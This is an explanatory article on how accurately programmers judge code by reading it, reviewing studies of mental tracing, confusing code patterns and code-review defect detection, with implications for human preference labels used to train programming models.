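# How reliably people judge code by reading it, and what this means for training programming models on human preference

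## What does it mean to judge code without running it?

Judging code by reading it means deciding, without running it, whether it does what it should. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) cites estimates that developers spend between 30 and 70% of their working time understanding code. Some of that time goes to code review, in which a developer reads someone else's code, usually without running it, to find defects or decide whether to accept it. A defect is a place where the code doesn't do what it should. To find one, a reader often has to work out step by step what the program would do on a particular input, which researchers call tracing or mental simulation.

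Here is a small Python function for averaging a list of numbers:

```python
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = total + n
    return total / len(numbers)
```

A reader might trace the function on the list 4, 8, 6. The variable `total` starts at 0, and the loop brings it to 4, then 12, then 18. The length of the list, `len(numbers)`, is 3, so the function returns 18 / 3, which is 6. This trace is correct. The reader could also try a longer list, negative numbers, or a list with a single entry, and the function would work each time. But with an empty list, the loop has nothing to go through, so `total` stays at 0. The length is also 0, so the last line divides 0 by 0 and Python stops with an error.

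Real software fails this way too. The American non-profit MITRE maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The first example in its entry on division by zero, *CWE-369*, is a function that averages response times without checking whether there were any requests. In one of the observed cases the entry lists, "empty" content triggered the division.

The failure in `average` is easy to miss largely because no line looks wrong. The code lacks a check for the empty list. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) draws on an older distinction between errors of commission, which a reader can see on the page, and errors of omission, where the reader has to notice that something is absent. To notice this, the reader needs some prior idea of what the code should contain.

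### Tracing, understanding and deciding

Understanding `average` can mean doing any of several things, and a reader can be good at one and poor at another.

Tracing is the narrowest way to judge code without running it. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) defines it as mentally simulating a program on concrete inputs to get a concrete output, such as working out f(1) for a given function f. Tracing takes patience and some memory (people can hold only a handful of variables in mind at once), but it doesn't require knowing what the program is for. Understanding the code on all inputs means knowing what f(x) is for any x. A reader who understands the function `average` this way can describe what it does with any list, including that it fails on an empty one.

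Deciding whether code is correct requires a specification, a statement of which inputs are allowed and what the output should be for each. Without one, there is no answer to whether `average` has a defect. If the specification rules out empty lists, the function is fine. If it requires 0 for an empty list, the function is faulty. The function is also faulty if it is supposed to behave like Python's own `mean()`, which raises a `StatisticsError` when the data is empty, according to the Python documentation's *statistics* page. This fault is easy to overlook because `average` also raises an error, but not the one the caller is prepared to handle. If the specification doesn't cover empty lists, two careful readers can disagree about whether the function is correct without either having misread the code.

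A verdict of "correct" is a claim about every allowed input. Write P for the program, A(x) for "the specification allows input x", and S(x, y) for "the specification accepts y as the output for x". Then:

- P is correct if, for every x such that A(x), S(x, P(x)) holds.
- P is faulty if there is at least one x such that A(x) holds and S(x, P(x)) does not.

Tracing the program on one input a shows only whether S(a, P(a)) holds. A single trace can therefore prove that a program is faulty, but proving it correct by tracing requires going through every allowed input, which is rarely feasible. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion.

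Readers get around this by reasoning about whole groups of inputs. For `average`, a reader might argue that after the loop has handled the first k numbers, `total` is their sum, so at the end it is the sum of the whole list, and dividing by the length gives the average. Rounding aside, this argument holds for every non-empty list. A reader who forgets the empty list has a convincing but wrong argument that the function works for every list, and tracing more lists of ordinary length will only make it more convincing.

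*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) uses the same strict standard of correctness. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. The experiment presented short functions to 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each function came with a description and an AI-written assertion about its result. An assertion counted as correct if no permitted input could make it raise an error, and incorrect otherwise.

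One of the functions returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion for it rebuilds the expected answer from the first list without removing repeats. The assertion still holds on both worked examples in the function's description, because neither has a repeated element in its first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion's expected answer is [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

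Tracing the code with the right input would have exposed the problem in under a minute. Thinking of that input is harder, and people don't seem to start by looking for it. In a follow-up where ten programmers thought aloud, they judged an assertion incorrect 29 times and worked through a failing example in 18 of those cases. In 14 of the 18, they used the example to confirm a suspicion they already had.

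Research on reading code has rarely tested whether people can judge if code is correct. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) extended an earlier survey to March 2026 and counted the tasks used in experiments. Participants had to answer comprehension questions in 37 studies, give a program's output in 30, write a summary in 25, find a bug in nine and determine whether the code was correct in only one.

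The label a study gives to what it measures may not show what people were asked to do. Wyrich and colleagues, who mapped 95 comprehension experiments published between 1979 and 2019, found that experiments often define what they measure only by how they measure it. They give the example of a study of variable names that reported on "comprehension" but measured how long people took to find a defect. The same question can also test different things. In Feitelson's scheme, people can predict an output with the code in view by interpreting one instruction at a time, but predicting it after the code has gone from the screen tests whether they understood the code as a whole. A high score for predicting outputs is therefore weak evidence that the same people could be trusted to approve code.

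### Edge cases and overlapping threads

An edge case is an unusual but permitted input or state. The empty list is one for `average`, and the repeated 1 is one for the function that compares two lists. If the specification for `average` excludes empty lists, an empty list is no longer an edge case, and the defect is in the code that passed it in.

In the examples so far, one step follows another in a fixed order. Concurrent code has two or more sequences of steps, called threads, that run during overlapping periods and can affect each other, as when a ticket shop's server handles two purchases at once. Klein's Python tutorial *4. Threads and Threading* describes a thread as an execution path within a process, which is a running program. A photo app might save a picture in one thread while another responds to the user's taps. Threads in the same process can read and change the same data, which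 can cause problems.

Suppose the shop keeps a count of tickets sold, now at 5, and two threads each add 1 to it. The Python instruction for this, `x += 1`, takes several operations, although it looks like a single step. The Python documentation's *Glossary* uses it as its example of such an instruction. Each thread has to read the old value, add 1 and store the result. If thread A reads 5, and thread B also reads 5 before A has stored anything, both store 6, and the shop has counted only one of the two tickets it sold. If A had finished before B began, the count would be 7.

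An interleaving is one particular order in which the steps of several threads happen, and a race condition is a defect in which the result depends on that order. A program with a race condition can give different results on two runs with the same input, so even a successful run is weak evidence that the code is correct. A reviewer of concurrent code has to check that it works for every allowed input under every possible interleaving.

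### How to measure a reader's reliability

A reader judging whether code is correct can err by accepting faulty code (false acceptance) or rejecting correct code (a false alarm). The detection rate is the share of defects in the code that the reader finds.

Detection rate and false acceptance are related, but the first counts defects and the second counts programs. If a reader finds one of a program's five defects, the detection rate is only 20%, but the reader will still rightly reject the program. An experiment may be able to measure only one of the two. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, planted small errors in short Java methods, such as changing a number by one or swapping a plus for a minus, and had 35 people look for them. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in code they had written themselves than in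 code they had produced with an AI chat assistant. This result compares detection rates. It can't show how often the same people would accept a faulty method in ordinary review, where nobody has told them that something is wrong, because every method contained errors and participants were asked to find them.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the most familiar measure and probably the most misleading. Suppose a reader judges 100 programs, of which 30 are faulty, each with a single defect:

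| | Reader rejects | Reader accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Correct programs | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The reader correctly rejects 15 faulty programs and correctly accepts 65 working ones, for an accuracy of 80%, but also accepts half of the faulty programs. Accuracy is still high mainly because most of the programs are correct and the false alarm rate is low, with only 5 of the 70 correct programs (about 7%) rejected. Someone who accepted all 100 programs without reading them would score 70%. For whoever uses the approved code, the most important figure is the share of accepted programs that are faulty, which is 15 in 80, or nearly 19%.

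The same table gives a worse result for Kaufman and Murali's participants, who recognised 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. If people judged whole programs at those rates (an assumption, since assertions are much shorter), they would get about 66 of the 100 verdicts right, fewer than the 70 they would get by accepting everything. Their approval would still be slightly useful, because the faulty share would fall from 30% of all programs to about 23% of the accepted ones.

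Often nobody knows the right answer, and researchers fall back on agreement between raters. Raw agreement flatters people who mostly say yes. Two readers who each accept 80% of programs at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If the two readers actually agree on 84% of programs, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. When Arvan and colleagues graded students' summaries of what code does, two graders per answer, their kappa was 0.57, even though they had settled on a grading scheme together beforehand. Their five professional engineers, asked to rank eight Java methods by how hard they were to understand, contradicted one another on 13 of the 28 possible pairs. After two further rounds of feedback and discussion the number was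 down to 4.

However, programmers can agree with one another and still be wrong. Nine in ten of those who saw the faulty assertion about common elements accepted it.

The last measure is how well confidence matches accuracy. When the match is good, verdicts a reader feels 90% sure of are right about 90% of the time, and a team can send the doubtful cases to a second reader or a test. In Kaufman and Murali's study, confidence didn't help identify wrong verdicts. It averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not participants judged it correctly. Time was slightly more informative, as participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted it took 97.

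These measures matter more now that people review a great deal of code written by AI models and human judgments help train those models. Typically, a person compares two outputs from a model and records which is better as a preference label. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the person compares two programs by reading them and misses a defect in the one they choose, the label favours a faulty program, and the reward model learns from that label as it does from any other.

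## How do programmers trace a program in their heads, and where does it go wrong?

A reader tracing a program can lose track of a value, assume the code does what similar code usually does, or misunderstand what an instruction means.

### Losing track of values

Suppose a reader wants to know the value of `e` at the end of this program:

```python
a = 6
b = 2
c = a - b
d = 3
e = c + d
```

Programmers can trace a program from the top, as the computer does, and remember each value along the way: `a` is 6, `b` is 2, `c` is 4, `d` is 3, so `e` is 7. Crichton and colleagues call this linear tracing. In on-demand tracing, the reader starts at the last line, sees that `e` depends on `c` and `d`, goes up to find `c`, sees that `c` depends on `a` and `b`, and goes up again to find those. A linear reader has to remember values that may not matter until much later. An on-demand reader has fewer values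 to remember but also has to keep track of what each one was for. For example, after working out that `c` is 4, they have to remember that they still need to add `d`.

Both strategies depend on working memory, which holds a limited amount of information for current use. Crichton and colleagues studied it in four experiments, each with 15 people who knew basic Python and were told not to write anything down. The first tested memory alone. Participants saw ten assignments such as `x = 4` for two seconds each, then tried to recall every variable's value. They recalled 6.5 values on average when the variables were single letters and 7.2 when they were common nouns, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People varied a lot, and five of the 15 averaged nine or more with both kinds of name.

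The second experiment added arithmetic. Participants saw an 11-line program one line at a time and couldn't look back. Each line defined a new variable, mostly by adding or subtracting earlier ones, and the first wrong answer ended the run. Runs ended near line 8 on average, counting a flawless run as reaching line 12. Of the 101 wrong answers, 53 looked like swaps between two variables. For example, if x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13, someone who answers 1 for x − b has probably used t's value instead of b's. The researchers counted the other 48 as calculation errors. The calculation errors tended to come early (median line 3.5) and the swaps late (median line 7), when there were more variables to confuse.

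Some of the swaps may have been arithmetic mistakes. A wrong answer counted as a swap if any mix-up of earlier variables could have produced it, so the more variables there are, the more wrong answers count. But if the swaps are real, they're harder for a reviewer to correct than forgotten values, because a reviewer who has swapped two values has no reason to look them up again.

Readers of real code can look back, and the last two experiments allowed this. In the first, the whole program was on the screen, but every line was blurred except the one under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could track where people looked. After exclusions for very low scores, 12 participants remained. They traced on demand in 55% of trials and linearly in 45%, and nine of them used the same strategy at least 70% of the time. On-demand readers returned to each line an average of 1.37 more times than linear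 readers. Crichton and colleagues interpret this as more forgetting, though moving back and forth is also part of the strategy. The difference in revisits disappeared in the final experiment, which put the steps into separate functions and showed one function at a time. About half the traces were still linear. In these, participants seemed to click through the functions, remember what they could and piece the answer together at the end.

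It's hard to say how far these results apply to real code. The test programs only added and subtracted small whole numbers. They had no loops or conditions, their variables never changed, and they had no recognisable purpose. A recognisable purpose might make real code easier to follow, but a list takes up more of the reader's memory than a digit, and when a variable changes, the reader has to replace the old value with the new one. Anyone tracing two threads also has to keep their place in both. Crichton and colleagues found functions in Python's standard library with up to 18 variables in use at once, well beyond the seven or so that people recalled. Pen and paper would help, but the researchers point out that the review pages of GitHub, a site where developers share and review code, had nowhere to write temporary notes.

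### Expecting the usual

Programmers don't trace every line they read. Someone who has seen many loops that add up a total will recognise the one in `average` and move on. In a 1984 paper, Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich called such stock fragments programming plans. They also described "rules of discourse", conventions that programmers expect each other to follow, such as leaving out code that has no effect. According to earlier research that Crichton and colleagues cite, experts turn to tracing when the code doesn't resemble a pattern they already know. Relying on familiar patterns saves a great deal of effort, but it can lead programmers to misread code that resembles a familiar plan but differs in some detail.

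*What Makes Code Hard to Understand?* (Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine, 2013) tested how expectations affect tracing by asking 162 people to predict the exact output of ten Python programs of 3 to 24 lines. Each program had two or three slightly different versions, and each person saw one version of each program. Of the 1,602 predictions, 1,007 (63%) were exactly right. This somewhat understates how often people understood the programs, because an answer with the right numbers but a missing comma or bracket didn't count as exact. The participants had programmed for nearly seven years on average, but 94 had at most a year of Python experience.

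One of the programs went roughly like this:

```python
for n in [1, 2, 3, 4]:
    print("Count:", n)

    print("Done")
```

In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop, and blank lines have no effect. The program therefore prints "Done" four times, once after each number. When there were no blank lines, 15% of answers treated the last line as if it came after the loop, compared with 59% when there were two. Experience made no detectable difference. People also took slightly less time on the version with blank lines (56 seconds on average, against 67), so the blank lines don't seem to have made them suspicious.

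Names can mislead in the same way. In this shortened version of another program from the experiment, a function called `twice` appears to double a number:

```python
def twice(num):
    num = num * 2

added = 4
twice(added)
print(added)
```

The program prints 4. Inside the function, `num` starts as 4 and becomes 8, but the function doesn't return the 8, so `added` doesn't change. The full program applied two such functions, `add_1` and `twice`, two times each. If they had worked as their names suggest, the result would have been 22. About half of the participants got it wrong. The program breaks Soloway and Ehrlich's convention against useless code, and a reader who trusts the convention will assume the calls do something.

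Even the spacing within a line affected the answers. One program multiplied a number by a slope and then added a constant. Participants were more likely to mistakenly do the addition first when the code had ordinary spacing than when its operators lined up in columns.

Overall, people with more years of Python experience were more likely to give a perfect answer. Defining functions in a different order from their use slowed beginners more than people who had often seen code arranged that way. But on a few programs, experience seems to have hurt. One program filtered two lists of numbers, printed the results, and then printed the numbers that the two original lists had in common, which were 8, 9 and 0. In 22% of cases people answered with 8 alone, the only number common to the filtered lists, and those with more Python experience were more likely to make this mistake. One participant said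 afterwards that comparing the filtered lists had seemed the next logical step. Experienced programmers also slowed down more than others when a program used `+` first to add numbers and then to join pieces of text, perhaps because real code rarely mixes the two so closely.

Programmers scored lower on an ordinary multiplication loop than on one that looked like it but started from 0, probably because 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 is harder to work out than anything times zero. Hansen and colleagues had predicted that experienced programmers would have trouble with the version that started from 0. The study used ten programs with several comparisons for each, so a few of the smaller effects could also be due to chance, but the effect of the blank lines is too large for that.

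### Misreading the language

A reader can remember every value, assume nothing and still get the wrong answer by misunderstanding an instruction. In the programming language C, the line `printf("%d", 013)` prints 11, because the leading zero makes 013 a number in base 8, with the value 1 × 8 + 3. A reader who doesn't know this will probably expect 13, however carefully they trace the code.

Researchers call small patterns like this atoms of confusion. *Atoms of Confusion* (Gopstein, 2017) defines confusion as believing that code will behave differently from how it does when run. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) picked 19 candidate patterns from winners of a contest for the most unreadable C programs. They then wrote pairs of snippets, about four lines each, with one containing the pattern and the other doing the same thing more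 plainly, such as `printf("%d", 11)` in place of the line above. Each of 73 participants predicted the output of 84 of the 126 snippets.

The best feature of the design is that both pieces of code in a pair do the same task, so a difference in error rates should come from how the code is written rather than how hard the task is. People did significantly worse with the pattern in 15 of the 19 cases. The gap in correct answers ranged from 10 percentage points, for using a number as a condition in `if (4 % 2)`, to 60 points, for numbers in base 8. The difference was not significant for the other four patterns, including code that does nothing, which barely affected the answers.

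The effect also appeared in longer programs. Gopstein and colleagues tidied the formatting of four of the contest winners and made a second version of each without the confusing patterns. The 43 participants were five times as likely to get the whole output right with the second version, and a quarter as likely to give up. Contest programs are deliberately confusing, but the 15 confirmed patterns also appear about once every 23 lines in 14 large, widely used C and C++ projects, according to *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018).

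*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Langhout and Aniche, 2021) repeated the experiment with 132 students, mostly in their first year. It tested 14 patterns, leaving out C patterns that don't exist in Java and including two about indentation that the C study had left out. Seven made a significant difference. Across all 14, students gave wrong answers for about 37% of the snippets with a pattern and about 13% of the plain ones. The table shows some of the patterns that both studies tested, with effect sizes for C (0.1 is small and 0.5 is large).

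| Pattern | Example in C | Effect size in C | Wrong in Java, with the pattern | Wrong in Java, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual way of writing a value | `printf("%d", 013)` | 0.60 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Logic used to decide what runs | `V1 && F2();` | 0.41 | 22 of 27 (81%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| Use a value, then add 1 to it | `V1 = V2++;` | 0.34 | 17 of 31 (55%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
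| Change of number type | `(double)(3/2)` | 0.29 | 13 of 23 (57%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| Missing braces | `if (V) F(); G();` | 0.14 | 13 of 32 (41%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Variable reused for a new purpose | `argc = 7;` | 0.12 | 12 of 25 (48%) | 18 of 32 (56%) |

In the second row, `V1 && F2()` means "V1 and F2", but the computer evaluates the right side only if the left side is true, so the line is an indirect way to run `F2` only when `V1` is true.

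Langhout and Aniche report that students were "2.7 up to 56 times more likely" to make mistakes with the seven confusing patterns. These figures are odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than the underlying percentages. For unusual ways of writing a value, 16 of 20 answers were wrong with the pattern and 10 of 22 without it. The odds ratio is 4.8, although the share of wrong answers rose only from 45% to 80%. The figure of 56 comes from a pattern with missing indentation, where 17 of 33 answers were wrong with the pattern and none of 26 without it. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 999, so the pattern clearly confuses students, but the study can't show by how much.

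### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In all these experiments, researchers inferred what people understood from the output they predicted. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) checked this inference by having five students and nine professional C++ programmers each talk through eight of the C snippets, and by interviewing them about their answers.

One snippet used `0 && 1 || 2` ("0 and 1, or 2") to test whether people know that C does "and" before "or". One of the professionals believed that C gives the two operations equal rank and works from left to right. He still got the right answer because the "and" is on the left, but the same belief would have given him the wrong answer for `2 || 1 && 0`. Two students got the snippet wrong for reasons unrelated to the order. One didn't know that C treats 2 as true, and the other thought that a condition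 had to contain a variable.

Wrong answers didn't always come from a misunderstanding either. One developer correctly said that `V1` was 2 and `V2` was 1, then wrote them down the other way round. The researchers suspect that the digits in the variable names caused the mistake, which would make it another case of swapped values. Of the 17 wrong answers, 10 seemed to result only from the pattern that the snippet was meant to test. A single pattern can also involve more than one gap in knowledge. One student still couldn't convert `013` after the interviewer told him that the zero meant base 8, and he answered 9.

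Gopstein and colleagues conclude that experiments of this kind may understate how much people misunderstand. Their data suggest that the effect on the score is modest. They identified three correct answers, out of 95, that rested on a mistaken belief. There may have been others that nobody voiced, but adding three errors to the 17 wrong answers wouldn't overturn the earlier results. The 60-point gap for base 8 still shows that the pattern leads people to wrong predictions. The objection is more serious for the labels, because people may get a snippet about operator order wrong for an unrelated reason.

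Even a small number of lucky answers matters for code review, because a reviewer who misunderstands a rule may predict the right output for one input, accept the code and be wrong about the next input. The instructions also promised participants that every program ran without error, a guarantee that reviewers don't have. Some participants used it to rule out their own doubts.

In the same study, students got 14 of their 40 answers wrong (35%) and professionals got 3 of 72 wrong (4%), which gives a rough idea of how much experience matters for these patterns. The researchers recruited students first to match the group in the 2017 experiment, so the error rates from that experiment probably overstate how often professional C programmers go wrong. Still, one professional who had written a widely used C++ library thought that converting a decimal number to a whole number in C rounds it, when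 it actually drops the decimals.

### Predicting the output of disguised code

Companies protect their software from copying by obfuscating it, which means rewriting the code to make it harder to understand without changing what it does. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) used obfuscation to find out which features of code readers rely on. They gave 50 computer science undergraduates 12 functions each, in Python or JavaScript, and asked what each function would return for a given input. The original functions were under 15 lines long. Students had 75 minutes and could use pencil and paper but no computer tools.

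Only 36.5% of the 600 answers were right. Even for the original code, about 40% were right, well below the 63% in Hansen and colleagues' experiment. Part of the reason is that the questions took a lot of work. One function returned numbers from a sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous three, and students had to find the value for 14, which is 927. Only one of the 12 students who saw it in its original form or with misleading names got it right. Most of the others gave small numbers such as 3, 5 or 15, which suggests that they guessed without doing the additions. Many students also barely knew the language they were reading. The 14 who had never used Python got 32% of the Python questions right, compared with 51% for those with up to a year of experience. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how professionals would do on code they work with every day.

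The comparison between versions gave a stranger result:

| Version of the function | Python, correct | JavaScript, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 of 64 (38%) | 29 of 67 (43%) |
| Meaningless names | 31 of 59 (53%) | 10 of 47 (21%) |
| Misleading names | 30 of 60 (50%) | 16 of 61 (26%) |
| Rearranged control flow | 26 of 61 (43%) | 16 of 62 (26%) |
| Meaningless names and rearranged control flow | 27 of 56 (48%) | 10 of 63 (16%) |

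In JavaScript, every way of disguising the code lowered students' scores. But in Python, students scored lowest on the original code and highest when the variables had meaningless names. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original names led students to guess what the code did, and that removing those names made them trace it properly.

This fits what happened with `twice`, where a name encouraged people to assume instead of tracing, but the evidence for it here is weak. If all the answers were independent, a gap as large as the one between 38% and 53% would turn up by chance about one time in ten. But each student answered 12 questions and there were only ten Python functions, so the answers weren't independent, and chance would produce such a gap even more often. JavaScript's fall from 43% to 16% is much harder to explain by chance.

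The response times also count against the explanation that the original Python names tempted students into hasty guesses. The quickest answers were the most accurate, with over 75% correct in the two fastest groups, and accuracy fell as students took longer. Hasty guessing should have produced the opposite pattern. The quick answers may have come from stronger students or easier functions, but they give no sign that familiar names misled students. A larger experiment, with more functions and readers who know Python well, would be needed to show whether hiding the names makes people better at tracing.

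## What share of defects do reviewers find by reading?

Researchers measure how many defects reviewers catch by giving them a program with known defects and counting how many each person reports. In most of these experiments, reviewers found between 30% and 60% of the defects on average.

### Reading compared with testing

The early experiments compared reading with testing, in which people run the program and check its output. In functional testing, the tester chooses inputs based on the specification, without looking at the code. In structural testing, the tester chooses inputs based on the code, often aiming to execute every statement at least once.

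Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, surveyed four experiments comparing defect-detection techniques: Hetzel (1976), Myers (1978, *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*), Basili and Selby (1985, *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*), and Kamsties and Lott (1995).

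| Experiment | Participants | Programs | Average share found, all methods | Reading compared with testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hetzel | 39 students and professionals | Three, of 64 to 170 statements | About half | Worse |
| Myers | 59 professionals | One, of 63 statements, with 15 defects | About a third | No clear difference, but slower |
| Basili and Selby, professionals | 32 | Three, of 147 to 365 lines, with 28 defects | 50% | Better |
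| Basili and Selby, students | 29 and 13, in two groups | Three per group, of 145 to 365 lines | 55% and 40% | As good as functional testing |
| Kamsties and Lott, second run | 23 students | Three, of 260 to 282 lines, with 36 defects | About half | No clear difference |

In all of these except Myers's, readers followed a set method. They wrote down what each small block of code did, combined these notes into a description of the whole program, and compared this with the specification. For `average`, a reader would write "adds up the numbers" and "divides the total by how many there are". If the specification said what to do with an empty list, the reader would have a good chance of noticing that the description didn't mention that case.

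Myers let his readers work however they liked, in nine teams of three. The members of each team read the code separately and then met to list the defects. The teams did about as well as the testers, but each tester worked alone, so reading was a good deal less productive per person. Myers didn't assign people to methods at random. He tried to balance the groups by experience, but the reading teams ended up with the more experienced people, which makes the result for reading look a little worse still.

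Basili and Selby's experiment gives the best case for reading. The participants were professionals from NASA and one of its contractors, with an average of ten years' experience. Each of them used code reading, functional testing and structural testing, each on a different program. They found 5.1 defects per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. The researchers' estimates imply that these were roughly 60%, 50% and 39% of the defects present. Participants also found more defects per hour by reading, although most of their earlier experience was with functional testing and the code had no comments.

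It's hard to say why reading did so much better there than in Hetzel's experiment, which used a similar reading method and one of the same programs, though Basili and Selby had it rewritten in another language. In Hetzel's data, the choice of program made more difference than the choice of method. *Applying Meta-Analytical Procedures to Software Engineering Experiments* later tried to combine the experiments statistically, but they varied so much that the results were unstable and supported no single reliable conclusion. So there is no good evidence that reading is generally better or worse than the kinds of testing used in these experiments, but the evidence that both miss many defects is much more consistent.

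Running the program didn't help more partly because testers failed to report many of the defects it exposed. Basili and Selby recorded the testers' inputs, so they could separate these defects from the ones the inputs never exposed. On average, the inputs made 68% of a program's defects visible in the output, but testers reported only 70% of those, or a little under half of all the defects. They had to judge each output by eye, which is also a kind of reading. An automated test that compares the output with a stored correct answer avoids this problem, though somebody still has to choose the inputs and supply the right answers.

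The experiment also gives some evidence on defects of omission, like the missing check in `average`. Basili and Selby's readers found 56% of the omissions and 54% of the other defects, so omissions were no harder for them. This is probably because they had a written specification and a method that made them compare the code with it point by point. I wouldn't expect the same result from reviewers who only look through the code for mistakes, because they have neither.

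### Do people know how much they have missed?

After each session, Basili and Selby asked the professionals what share of the program's defects they thought they had found. On average, they estimated 75%, but they had found 50%.

People's estimates of the share of defects they had found correlated with the actual share at 0.79 for reading and 0.57 for structural testing, with no detectable correlation for functional testing. So a reader who thought they had done badly usually had, and a team could use these estimates to decide which code needs a second look. This is more encouraging than Kaufman and Murali's finding that confidence didn't help to identify wrong verdicts on assertions, but that finding concerns individual judgments. Someone who has spent hours on a program can probably tell whether they understood it. It's harder for them to tell which particular judgment is wrong, because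 they have no reason to doubt a judgment if they haven't noticed the defect.

The professionals found more defects by reading, but they preferred functional testing because they felt it was the most effective method. It was the method they knew best, and the one for which their estimates of their own success were least reliable. A team that chooses its methods by asking developers what works for them could easily make the same mistake.

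### Adding a second reader

If one reader finds half the defects, adding a second helps only to the extent that the second finds defects the first missed.

Suppose a program has 20 defects and two readers find 10 each. Their combined total depends on how many defects they both found. If the second reader is as likely to find a defect the first reader found as one the first reader missed, they will have about 5 in common and find about 15 in total, or 75%. If they find the same 10, the total stays at 10, or 50%.

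Two readers who work separately can still find more than 5 of the same defects, because some defects are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 10 of the 20 defects are easy, so that each reader has a 90% chance of finding any one of them, and the other 10 are hard, so that the chance is 10%. Each reader still finds 10 on average (9 easy and 1 hard). The chance that at least one reader finds a given defect is 1 − 0.1², or 99%, if it is easy and 1 − 0.9², or 19%, if it is hard. The pair should therefore find 9.9 easy defects and 1.9 hard ones, which is 11.8 out of 20, or 59%, so the second reader adds 9 percentage points instead of 25.

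More generally, let p be the chance that a reader finds a particular defect, and assume that it's the same for both readers. If p has mean m and variance v across the defects, then

expected share found by the pair = 1 − (1 − m)² − v.

In the example, m is 0.5 and v is 0.16, which gives 0.75 − 0.16 = 0.59. The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread, and all of it comes off the benefit of the second reader. More readers don't solve the problem quickly:

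| Number of readers | All defects equally hard | Half easy, half hard | Half obvious, half invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 67% | 50% |

Some real defects are harder to find than others. Basili and Selby's readers found 71% of the defects in calculations but only 21% of those in the handling of data structures. The 21% is a rough figure because it comes from only three defects. In one of them, the program didn't check whether its list of keywords was full, and in another it made two index entries for a word that appeared twice in a title.

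Myers still got his best results, for the cost, from pairs of people who tested the program independently and then pooled their findings. The evidence from industry is less favourable to large groups. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues followed developers at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment, for 18 months as they wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run). In each inspection, reviewers first read about 300 lines of code separately and then met to agree on a list of defects. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each of 88 inspections, and sometimes had two teams inspect the same code.

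Single reviewers found fewer defects than pairs, but teams of four found no more than pairs did. Splitting the reviewers into two separate teams didn't help either. In some of the inspections with two teams, the author had to fix the first team's defects before the second team began. This didn't clearly improve the results, and for teams of two it doubled the typical wait, from about 10 working days to 20. (Only four inspections used that arrangement, because the researchers dropped it for taking too long.)

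The typical overlap between reviewers' lists of defects was zero, for pairs and for teams of four, so shared blind spots don't explain well why four reviewers did no better than two. If everyone had found the easy defects and missed the hard ones, the lists should have been similar. Porter and colleagues suspect that the meetings were part of the problem. Larger teams rejected a bigger share of the issues that individual reviewers had raised, and some of those may have been real defects. But the meetings also helped, since about 30% of the defects first came up there.

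The experiment may also have missed a real advantage to having four reviewers. Only 13 inspections had that many. The researchers' simulations suggested that even a handful of inspections of each type would be enough to detect small differences. But this depended on how much the number of defects varied between pieces of code, and the researchers had no way to count the defects that nobody found.

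They tried to estimate that number with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. If one reader finds *a* defects, another finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*. Two independent readers who find 10 each with 5 in common get 10 × 10 / 5 = 20, the correct total. With the mix of easy and hard defects above, they would have 8.2 in common and get an estimate of about 12. Together they would have found 11.8 defects, so they would conclude that almost none were left, when about 8 remained. At Lucent the method failed in the opposite direction, because reviewers often had no defects in common and the formula then divides by zero.

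A second reader is probably worth having, but two readers who each find half the defects won't necessarily find three quarters of them together.

### Changing the order and size of what people review

Another approach is to make the reading easier. Reviewers mostly read changes to existing code, and a change often includes both new tests and production code (the code that users will run). Some developers recommend reading the tests first, since they show what the code is supposed to do. Baum and colleagues had also argued that a good reading order would reduce the mental load on reviewers, which would make sense because people can hold only a few values in working memory.

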